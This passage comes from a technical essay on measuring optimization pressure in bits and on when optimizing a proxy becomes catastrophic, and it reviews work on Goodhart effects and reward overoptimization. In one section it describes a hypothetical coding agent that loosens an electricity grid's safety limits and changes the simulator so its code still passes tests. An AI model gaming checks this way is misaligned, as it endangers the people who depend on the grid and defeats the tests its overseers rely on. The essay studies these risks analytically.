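The figures for ad rankers, trading systems and language-model agents are all in bits, but each depends on a baseline and a unit of activity, such as one impression or one task. The table lists the main figures.

| System | What the figure measures | Bits | Baseline | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad ranker | Most it could select among ads | 23.3 | Any of 10 million ads, equally likely | Impression |
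| Ad ranker | Clicks up from 0.1% to 1% | 0.020 | Random ads | Impression |
| Ad ranker | Clicks up 5% from 1% | 0.000018 | Last year's ranker | Impression |
| Trading system | Choice of the best of 1,000 backtests | 10.0 | A random candidate | Search |
| Trading system | Most it could select among buying, selling and holding | 1.58 | Each equally likely | Day |
| Trading system | A signal that is right 60% of the time | 0.029 | Even odds | Bet |
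| Agent | Most it could select among tokens | About 16 | Any token, equally likely | Token |
| Agent | KL divergence at 0.01 nats per token | 721 | The model before training | Task of 50,000 tokens |
| Agent | Success up from 1% to 100% | 6.6 | The model before training | Task |
| Agent | Accuracy up from 26.1% to 42.5% | 0.09 | The model before training | Problem |

Only the last row comes entirely from an experiment. Meta reported the 5% rise in clicks, but the starting rate is an assumption, and most of the other rows use invented inputs.

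The order of the systems depends on the measure. The ad ranker can select the most in one choice, up to 23.3 bits, compared with 16 for one of the agent's tokens and 1.58 for a day's trading decision. The agent has by far the largest KL divergence from the base policy, at 721 bits. The effect on the outcome is a few hundredths of a bit for both the ranker and the trader, and between 0.09 and 6.6 bits for the agent.

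The ranker and the trader score nearly the same only because of the examples chosen. A trading signal that is right 55% of the time carries 0.007 bits, and a ranker that doubled a click rate of 0.1% would score 0.00056 bits. The two also differ when converted to best-of-n equivalents. The ranker matches the best of ten random ads, while the trader matches the best of about 1.3 random bets, since the better of two would win 75% of the time. The ranker's KL divergence is lower only because clicks are so rare.

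### Five conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires the same rule for choosing every baseline. The table uses random choice for the ranker's ceiling, even odds for the trading signal and the model before reward training for the agent. If random choice were the baseline throughout, the agent's figure would rise from 721 bits to about 650,000, because pretraining alone moves a model about 13 bits per token away from random choice.

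*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes other rules for choosing a baseline. Work on AI side effects often uses what would happen if the system did nothing. That rule fails here because an empty ad slot never gets a click, so any click has a baseline probability of zero and the KL divergence is infinite. The same happens with an agent that writes nothing. Another rule, which Kosoy proposed in 2021, uses the performance expected if the system always left the decision to a human. This could work for all three systems, with a marketer choosing the ad, a human trader placing the order and a programmer doing the task. But the figures would then show how the systems compare with people, and a system that searched very hard to reach human level would score about zero.

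The figures must also be measured over the same set of outcomes. The ranker's 23.3 bits are measured over ads and its 0.020 bits over clicks, while the agent's 721 bits are measured over text and its 6.6 bits over success. Reducing every result to success or failure helps, but the maximum still differs between systems. If the baseline succeeds with probability $p$, the KL divergence between success rates can't exceed $\log_2(1/p)$ for a system that does better than the baseline. This maximum is 10 bits for a click, 6.6 for the agent's task and 1 for an even bet. The ranker reaches 0.2% of its maximum, the trader 2.9% and an agent that always succeeds 100%.

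Measuring per day instead of per decision can reverse the order again. A ranker that fills a billion ad slots a day shifts clicks by 20 million bits a day, while a trader who uses the 60% signal once a day applies 0.029 bits. The agent would need to complete about three million tasks a day, at 6.6 bits each, to match the ranker. A day is in some ways a better unit than a decision, because a single agent task contains 50,000 token choices, each of which could count as a decision. But a daily total depends mostly on how many people use the system, and a lifetime total also depends on when its owner replaces it.

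The comparison should also use the pressure each system achieves, not the most it could achieve. The 23.3, 16 and 1.58 bits are all upper limits, and a ranker whose retrieval stage misses the best ads achieves much less than its limit.

Finally, the bits must all serve one goal. This matters most when someone adds them up over many choices.

### Adding bits over many choices

If a ranker makes a billion independent choices of 23 bits each, the bits do add up to 23 billion. That total measures how unlikely random choice would be to produce the same list of a billion ads. But the list as a whole was not a goal, because the ranker chose each ad separately to get a response from the person who would see it.

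The $\log_2(1/p)$ limit also applies to any single event that someone might want to bring about. Securing a particular result in an evenly balanced election counts as at most one bit of optimization, and bringing about a one-in-a-million event counts as at most about 20 bits.

The ranker's closest equivalent to a single outcome is the total number of clicks. At the click rates in the table, a billion random ads would get about a million clicks, and a billion ads chosen by the ranker would get about ten million. The KL divergence between the distributions of the two totals is about 20 million bits, which is less than a thousandth of the 23 billion but still a very large number for a tenfold rise in clicks.

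Many small searches are also much easier than one large search with the same number of bits. Suppose a burglar wants to open 1,000 doors, each with its own four-digit code. Finding all the codes counts as about 13,300 bits of selection, the same as finding the 4,000-digit code of a single safe. The safe could take up to $10^{4000}$ attempts, but the doors take at most ten million altogether, because the burglar knows when each one has opened.

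The effects of repeated choices accumulate when each choice acts on what the previous ones left behind, as might happen with one user's preferences. Suppose each post a person reads moves a taste up or down by a hundredth of a standard deviation, and random choice makes both directions equally likely. A ranker that picks an upward post 60% of the time applies 0.029 bits per post. After 1,000 posts, it has applied 29 bits to one person, whose taste has moved up by 2 standard deviations on average. Under random choice, the taste would usually end within about 0.3 standard deviations of where it began. If the ranker shows the 1,000 posts to 1,000 different people, the total is still 29 bits, but each person's taste moves up by only 0.002 standard deviations on average.

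This example assumes that every nudge lasts and that people never become harder to move. The three-month experiments on Facebook and Instagram suggest that real people may be more resistant.

A trader's bets accumulate because each one stakes the capital left by the last, and an agent's tokens accumulate when they all contribute to one task. A ranker's choices accumulate only if the ads it chooses change the people who see them.

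### The case for a universal unit

The history of information theory is the best reason to hope for a universal measure. In 1948 Claude Shannon ignored what messages meant and measured only how much uncertainty they removed. His measure worked for every kind of message, and optimization might also have a natural unit that nobody has found yet.

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, attempts something similar for goals. Qian defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a resource, such as money or compute, into progress towards its goal. When the resource compounds as a gambler's capital does, the growth rate is

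$$G = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,r) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $q$ gives the true probabilities, $r$ the baseline and $p$ the agent's beliefs. The divergence from the baseline is the growth available to an agent with correct beliefs, and the divergence from the agent's own beliefs is what it loses through error. Qian acknowledges that this is a generalized form of Kelly's result. For the gambler who believed that a 60% signal was right 70% of the time, the loss from error is slightly larger than the 0.029 bits available, so the capital shrinks.

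Qian also tested the theory on language models. Across classification, reasoning, sequential decisions and coding, growth rose almost one for one with the information a model had about the correct answer, with a slope of 0.953 over 42 data points. The fit across such different tasks is encouraging, but the theory already implies that growth equals information for a model that bets correctly on the information it has. The test therefore partly checks whether the models' confidence was well calibrated.

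Even this theory does not put different goals on one scale. Qian concedes that the values of agents with different goals cannot be compared in size, and argues that such agents share only a price for the resource they use. A price would allow one comparison, since companies that run ad rankers, trading systems and language-model agents all buy compute and could state what another hour of it is worth to them. But that figure would measure the commercial value of more compute, which may have little to do with how hard the system optimizes its proxy.

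Adding up the growth rates of several agents is also a problem. Earlier versions of Qian's paper claimed that the combined rate can't exceed the total uncertainty about the world the agents act on. An outside reviewer found a counterexample. If two agents both see every outcome in advance and bet their own money, each grows at the maximum rate, so their combined rate is twice the supposed limit. The corrected limit applies to agents that pool their money and knowledge and act as one.

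Shannon's bits are interchangeable, because a channel with enough capacity can carry speech, text or pictures, but no theorem allows anyone to exchange 20 bits of ad selection for 20 bits of code-breaking. The proof that six reasonable conditions lead back to expected utility is another reason to doubt that a universal measure exists.

### The case against any ranking

Others think that pressure has meaning only relative to a goal and a baseline. If so, there is no fact about which system applies more. The best support for this view comes from work on agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that anyone who measures agency must first choose a reference frame, which sets where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes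 in behaviour count as adaptation.

In their example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as pursuing the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Any system that does anything can be described in a similar way. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as counting only goals that help to predict behaviour.

An ad ranker's ceiling also depends on what counts as part of the system, and there are at least three reasonable choices. If the system is only the models that rank the shortlist, the ceiling is 11.6 bits. If it includes the retrieval stage, the ceiling is 23.3 bits. If it also includes the advertisers who write and target the ads, the ceiling is higher still.

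Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument without formally defining a frame, and their argument does not rule out every ranking. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people can say which of two cars is faster because they measure both against the road. Ad rankers, trading systems and agents have no obvious common reference.

A system could still rank above another if it led in every reasonable frame. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a similar ordering for measures of human power. That ordering leaves many pairs unranked, so on its own it can't support a single index or a theorem about a threshold. It would not rank the systems here either, because the ranker leads by ceiling per choice, the agent leads by KL divergence, and the order of the ranker and the trader reverses between KL divergence and best-of-n equivalents.

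### Comparisons that do hold

Comparisons are much more reliable when the systems share a method or a list of outcomes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses KL divergence to measure the degree of optimization in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The measure is only comparable within each method, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further than best-of-n sampling does, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes.

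Theoretical papers often need only this limited kind of comparison. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, treats optimization pressure as a parameter in a model of one agent, and lowering it means tightening the constraints on that agent.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* defines optimizing power, $k$, for optimizers in general, not just Boltzmann ones. The definition requires that raising $k$ never lowers the expected value of the agent's target, and that this expected value approaches its maximum as $k$ grows without limit. Replacing $k$ with its square, or with 1,000 times itself, would still meet both conditions, so they determine very little about its size. $k$ can therefore rank different settings of one optimizer, but not the settings of two different optimizers.

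Even different kinds of system can be compared if they share a list of outcomes. A language model that trades and a conventional forecasting program both produce returns, so they can be ranked by Sharpe ratio, as in the tests of FinMem and ARIMA. A company could also let a language model choose ads for some of its users and count the extra clicks. Those results would show which system does a given job better, but not how much pressure the same language model applies when it writes software.

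This position has the best support of the three. It explains why KL divergence gives smooth and useful results in experiments with one training method, and why the table gives no stable ranking of three systems with different methods and outcomes.

### Goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures the agent instead of the selection. It defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

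In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model of the mouse also gives this an 80% probability, and predicts the mouse's choice 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) better than a coin flip. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

For a known goal, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a starting value for the "rationality" of a model agent. At zero it acts at random, and at higher values it increasingly favours actions that serve the goal.
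2. Work backwards from the last step of the task to calculate how an agent with that rationality would act.
3. Compare the model's expected success at the goal with the real system's. Raise the rationality if the real system does better, and lower it if it does worse.
4. Repeat until the two match, then calculate how much better than chance the model predicts the real system's actions.

When the goal is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts a neural network that represents possible goals. It may miss the goal that fits best, so the result is a lower bound. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this version for cases such as a content recommender suspected of changing users' preferences in an unknown direction.

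MEG has a simple relation to KL divergence. If $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_{\text{random}}$ is random choice and $\pi_{\text{goal}}$ is the best goal-based model, then

$$\mathrm{MEG} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{random}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{goal}})$$

This measure subtracts whatever the goal can't explain, which deals with one of the main faults of KL divergence as a measure of pressure. A ranker that shows everyone the same ad, with an average click rate, has a KL divergence of 23 bits from random choice but scores about zero for pursuing clicks.

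MEG does not solve the problem of units. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of options, summed over all decisions. A perfect ranker would therefore score 23.3 bits per impression, a perfect trader 1.58 bits a day and a perfect agent up to about 800,000 bits over 50,000 tokens, the same ceilings as before. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

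The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a small grid world where an agent must reach a target while avoiding a cliff, an agent that acted perfectly got a lower MEG score for the official goal when the target area was larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. MEG also doesn't distinguish between helping the goal and harming it. A ranker that always showed the ad least likely to get a click would score as high as a perfect one.

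Calculating MEG also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so an outsider couldn't do it from records of ads or trades. The result depends on which variables the analyst thinks the goal might involve. For example, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation counts as fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal states, which might help identify the right variables.

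Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Someone must first specify the goal precisely, which is rarely possible outside toy examples. A mouse seeking cheese, for instance, might want this piece or any piece, and might want it now or later. They add that when two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

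The problem of competition is serious for ad rankers and trading systems, since auctions and markets consist of systems responding to one another. The conclusion about objectivity seems too strong, because a measure can depend on a stated goal and still give the same result for everyone who accepts that goal.

### General intelligence

A critic in the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* objects that bits of selection are a measure for one problem at a time, while the term "optimisation power" suggests a general ability. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

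$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum covers every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum.

Agents score higher on this measure if they can do many kinds of task. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score. Ad rankers and trading systems would presumably score very low for the same reason, and a language-model agent would score higher because it can attempt many kinds of task. But a low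 score would not show that a ranker puts little pressure on clicks, just as Deep Blue's low score doesn't show that it is a weak optimizer at chess.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness developed a way to approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but noted that building a practical test is not straightforward.

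The choice of programming language is a deeper problem. Changing the language can lengthen an environment's description by 100 bits, which divides its weight by $2^{100}$. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this makes the measure "entirely subjective". Even with a fixed language, environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe determine almost the entire score, although almost all environments take more, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure decisions in many environments but rejects the preference for simple ones as a basis for the definition.

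### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the observer's role explicit. It calculates the probability that a system is an "agent", best described by a goal it pursues, rather than a "device", best described by a rule linking inputs to outputs. The observer starts with even odds, assigns probabilities to the possible goals and rules, and updates the odds as the system acts.

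A system can have a simple goal even if its workings are complicated. The paper's example is the neural network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which would take a huge list of numbers to describe as a rule but is easy to describe as trying to win at Go. By the same reasoning, a trillion-parameter ad ranker would probably count as an agent that seeks clicks or conversions. The algorithm that sold futures before the 2010 Flash Crash would count as a device, since "sell 9% of the last minute's volume" describes it completely.

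Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the method strongly favoured the hypothesis that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds that it was an agent rose to nearly 100,000 to 1. The researchers explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon outweighed the inefficiency of the route. The less efficient run produced stronger evidence of a goal, so these odds are a poor guide to how strongly a system optimizes.

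## Is there an amount of optimization beyond which a proxy becomes dangerous?

A danger threshold would be an amount of optimization pressure beyond which we should expect pursuing a proxy to cause catastrophic harm. Overoptimization is much milder. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it only made the language models' answers worse. Several theoretical results describe when a proxy fails under pressure, but none gives a threshold that applies to every system, because the limit depends on how good the proxy is and how often it makes very large errors.

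### What counts as a catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, gives conditions under which strong optimization of a fixed proxy provably leads to catastrophe. The paper studies consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. In the paper's model, a designer assigns a proxy reward to every possible outcome. An agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer's true reward for an outcome lies between −1 and 1.

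Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The "contemporary value" is the best average true reward someone could get by choosing a policy with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and stay there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The "primordial value" is the best average true reward from an agent that understands its environment completely but maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. If a superintelligent robot maximized the output of an untrained network that scored camera images, it would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest.

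The safety threshold lies between these two values, and performance counts as catastrophic if its average falls below the threshold. If the threshold is just below the contemporary value, even a small loss can count as a catastrophe, so the argument matters most when the two values are far apart, as they are for the robot.

The paper's practical example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A designer could block either trick after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

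### Four million bits

Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{a}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v\,\|\,b)$$

Here $I$ is the information the proxy carries about the true reward, and $v$ is the safety threshold. The primordial term $b$ is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The attainability $a$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. The KL divergence treats $v$ and $b$ as probabilities of the same yes-or-no event.

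Suppose the attainability is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the primordial term is 0.001. The KL divergence is then

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 3.98 \text{ bits}$$

Dividing by one in a million gives about 4 million bits. If the proxy contains less information than that, a fully capable agent will on average perform below the threshold.

A simple case shows why the number is so large. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a true reward of 1, and all the others have a true reward of 0. The designer can specify one safe outcome with about 10 bits, but the agent almost certainly can't attain it. The designer therefore has to list many safe outcomes in the hope that the agent can attain at least one. A list of 693,000 gives a 50% chance of this and takes about 6.9 million bits. According to the theorem, no description shorter than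 4 million bits would work.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Attainability | Safety threshold | Primordial term | Minimum information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.5 | 0.001 | 4.0 million |
| One in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 4,000 |
| One in a billion | 0.5 | 0.001 | 4.0 billion |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 0.001 | 530,000 |
| One in a million | 0.9 | 0.001 | 8.5 million |
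| One in a million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 740,000 |
| One in a million | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 9.0 million |

Attainability matters far more than the other inputs, because the minimum is inversely proportional to it.

Four million bits is half a megabyte, about the size of a novel in plain text. A person who compares two answers supplies at most one bit, so a proxy learned only from comparisons would need at least 4 million, 13 times as many as Aouad and colleagues used in their largest dataset. But reward models usually start from pretrained language models, which may already contain a lot of information about what people want, so a requirement of this size is not obviously out of reach.

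Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they assume much larger inputs. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure looks like a mistake, because the formula counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, 10 bits are enough, however long the full description would be. A requirement of one terabyte implies that only one outcome in 2^8,000,000,000,000 is safe. That could be true if the outcomes include every possible stream of data, since nearly all such streams are noise, but then the argument depends heavily on assuming that noise is as easy to reach as any other outcome.

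The 4 million bits measure the information the designer puts into the proxy, not optimization pressure. The theorem assumes an agent that has already found the best policy for that proxy, so the figure doesn't show how many bits of selection are safe.

### Are outcomes independent?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, knowing that people hate a blackout in January would not help predict whether they would hate one in February. The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable. But people formed their preferences in the world as it is, so easily attainable outcomes are probably better than random ones.

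Reward models are useful only because they generalize from their training examples. Marklund and colleagues allow for this in a second theorem by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that $a$ becomes the chance of attaining an outcome in the group.

How much generalization helps depends on whether the same environments make all of a group's outcomes attainable. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 1 in 1,000, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to 4,000. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues instead assume that an environment makes either all of a group's outcomes attainable or none of them. The group then has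 the same chance as a single outcome, so the minimum stays at 4 million bits. They conclude that generalization is unlikely to overcome the problem.

Their assumption seems wrong for broad groups. A grid operator can nearly always keep the power on for a year, but has almost no chance of producing one particular year of log files, because the logs depend on the weather and on demand. Nearly all the logs it might produce belong to the group "the power stayed on", so that group's attainability is close to 1, which reduces the minimum to about 4 bits. The theorem therefore no longer shows that a safe proxy is hard to write, though it may still be hard, since the designer must define the group in a way that the agent can't exploit. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

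The theorem also applies only if the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent might be safer if it kept learning what the designer wants, for instance by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They also acknowledge that developers often deploy a trained system with frozen parameters, and that such a system does not explicitly optimize an objective while in use. They claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development, but this is too strong because the results hold only where these assumptions do.

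### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy too poor to be safe under full optimization can still be useful under weak optimization. They start from the policies that look best to someone with no information, choose among them at random, and then shift probability towards those with a higher expected proxy reward:

$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(\pi)}$$

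$P_0$ is the random choice, $\hat r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected proxy reward and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent achieves the contemporary value. The theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, states that for any limit on the proxy's information, however low, some proxy within that limit beats the contemporary value at some positive $\lambda$. It requires only that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in practice.

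The result makes sense because the first small increase in $\lambda$ changes the average true reward in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true reward, so even a proxy only slightly better than chance helps at first. But the theorem doesn't determine how much pressure is right, and the value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of the proxy, as the power of a Boltzmann optimizer does.

An invented example shows how much the right amount can vary. Suppose the true values of most options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy ranks these options correctly. A few options are loopholes, which score higher than everything else on the proxy but have a true value of −1. A system chooses an option by best-of-n sampling.

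| Share of loopholes | Draws with the best average result | KL, in nats | Draws at which the result is no better than one draw | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 22 | 2.1 | 287 | 4.7 |
| One in a million | 706 | 5.6 | 288,000 | 11.6 |
| One in a billion | 22,000 | 9.0 | 288 million | 18.5 |

Choosing the best of 1,000 options is harmful in the first case and close to ideal in the second, even though the systems, the method and the number of bits are the same. The cases differ only in how common the loopholes are, and someone who tested a few hundred options might not see any loopholes in either the second case or the third.

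### How much optimization can the data support?

A proxy usually improves with more data, so more data should make stronger optimization worthwhile. Aouad and colleagues estimate how much stronger. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the designer learns about them from $M$ comparisons between pairs. Only a share $s$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

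$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2sM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget in nats.

The KL part is the familiar square-root limit. The data part follows from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2sM$ are relevant to the prompt. The designer has learned nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At most, the designer can use the data to identify the best of about $2sM$ answers. The same kind of limit applies to the best of that many random draws.

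Suppose $M$ is 300,000 and $s$ is 1%. The data can support at most 8.7 nats, for a gain of up to 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to 11.0 nats, but would raise the maximum gain by only 12%, to 4.7 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a proxy that performs nearly as well as the limit allows, but this guarantee uses $\ln(s\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\ln(1+2sM)$ and covers only the first 2.0 nats in the example. The theory therefore gives a wide range, 2.0 to 8.7 nats. The range depends on $s$, which they describe as a stylized measure of how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others.

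Optimizing past the data limit is not necessarily dangerous in this model. The constructed proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the data, so its errors average out, and further optimization stops raising the expected true reward but never lowers it. The expected true reward can fall only if the proxy is worse than the data allow, which is probably the case for most trained reward models.

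The researchers increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. For every proxy, they found the number of draws that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$.

This is good evidence that the benefits of data grow very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A function of $\ln M$, without the square root, explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and the difference was not statistically significant. The square root fit significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. When noise changed a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95–96%. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly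 test the rule of 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

The square-root limit assumes that extreme scores are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the limit can fail without this assumption. They treat the proxy as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that value rises. With such an error, for any average proxy score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches that score within that budget.

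The proof works by making scores above a very high cutoff slightly more common. For example, if the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, scores above $10t$ are a hundred times rarer than scores above $t$.

| Cutoff | How often the new policy exceeds it | Rise in the average score | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | About 20 | 0.082 |
| 1 million | 1 time in 1,000 | About 2,000 | 0.020 |
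| 1 billion | 1 time in 10,000 | About 200,000 | 0.003 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the average score rises by a factor of 10,000 while the KL divergence falls. If the error is independent of the true reward, all of this increase is error, and the policy's true performance is the same as the base policy's.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to describe an optimized policy that does no better than its base policy. Its optimization is wasted, but this is not a catastrophe as Marklund and colleagues define one. The result also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a KL penalty would more likely let both the reward and the KL divergence grow, which might improve true performance.

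The conclusion can reverse when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually raises the average true reward without limit, so there is no threshold to find.

That result depends on the proxy's error being independent of the true reward. In the paper's counterexample, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact when the true reward is below −1 or above 1, but has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1. If a system accepts only options with a proxy score of at least 1, their average true reward is 0.74. Raising the cutoff to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because most options that pass now have true rewards between −1 and 1 and large errors. The paper says the average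 approaches 0 as the cutoff keeps rising, but it actually approaches 1, because among options with errors, those with true rewards near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. The example still shows that independence matters, because with independent errors the average would have grown without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They infer that the decline Gao and colleagues saw probably came from errors that depend on the true reward, although OpenAI's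 reward models may also have had heavier tails.

The simplest protection is a proxy with a maximum score. A click is worth either 0 or 1, so a single impression can't have a heavy-tailed click score. Trading is harder because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Stricter limits than KL

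Other measures of distance from the base policy penalize rare extremes more heavily than KL divergence does. One is Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by a number called the order. At order 1 it equals KL divergence, and at higher orders it gives more weight to options that have become much more likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the average proxy reward, even for many heavy-tailed rewards.

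Their limit depends on a tail parameter $\theta$, defined so that the chance of a score above $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-t^\theta}$. Tails are normal when $\theta$ is 2 and heavy when it is below 1. For large budgets, the maximum reward grows as the budget to the power $1/\theta$. Doubling the budget therefore multiplies the maximum by 1.4 with normal tails, by 2 when $\theta$ is 1, and by 4 when $\theta$ is 0.5. The same budget can allow very different maximum rewards, depending on $\theta$.

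Best-of-n sampling is better behaved than KL-limited training in general, because it can't make any option more than $n$ times as likely. If $\theta$ is 0.5 and a single draw averages 2, the best of 1,000 draws averages about 58 and the best of a million about 209. This growth is fast, but far short of the unlimited reward that a small KL budget permits.

The power-law scores in the table above have even heavier tails, and no value of $\theta$ covers them. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues also limits only the proxy reward, so a policy that stays within the limit can still do badly on the true objective.

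Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide a guarantee about the true objective. They measure a proxy's quality by its correlation $r$ with the true reward under the base policy, and distance by chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\pi(x)^2}{\pi_0(x)} - 1$$

When the agent went from deleting a user's files once in a billion tasks to once in a hundred, the KL divergence was only 0.15 nats, but the chi-squared divergence was about 100,000.

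If all gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with the true reward. The policy can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations of the error, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

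This makes it possible to calculate a safe amount of selection for a given proxy. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed and a system picks at random from the options above a cutoff.

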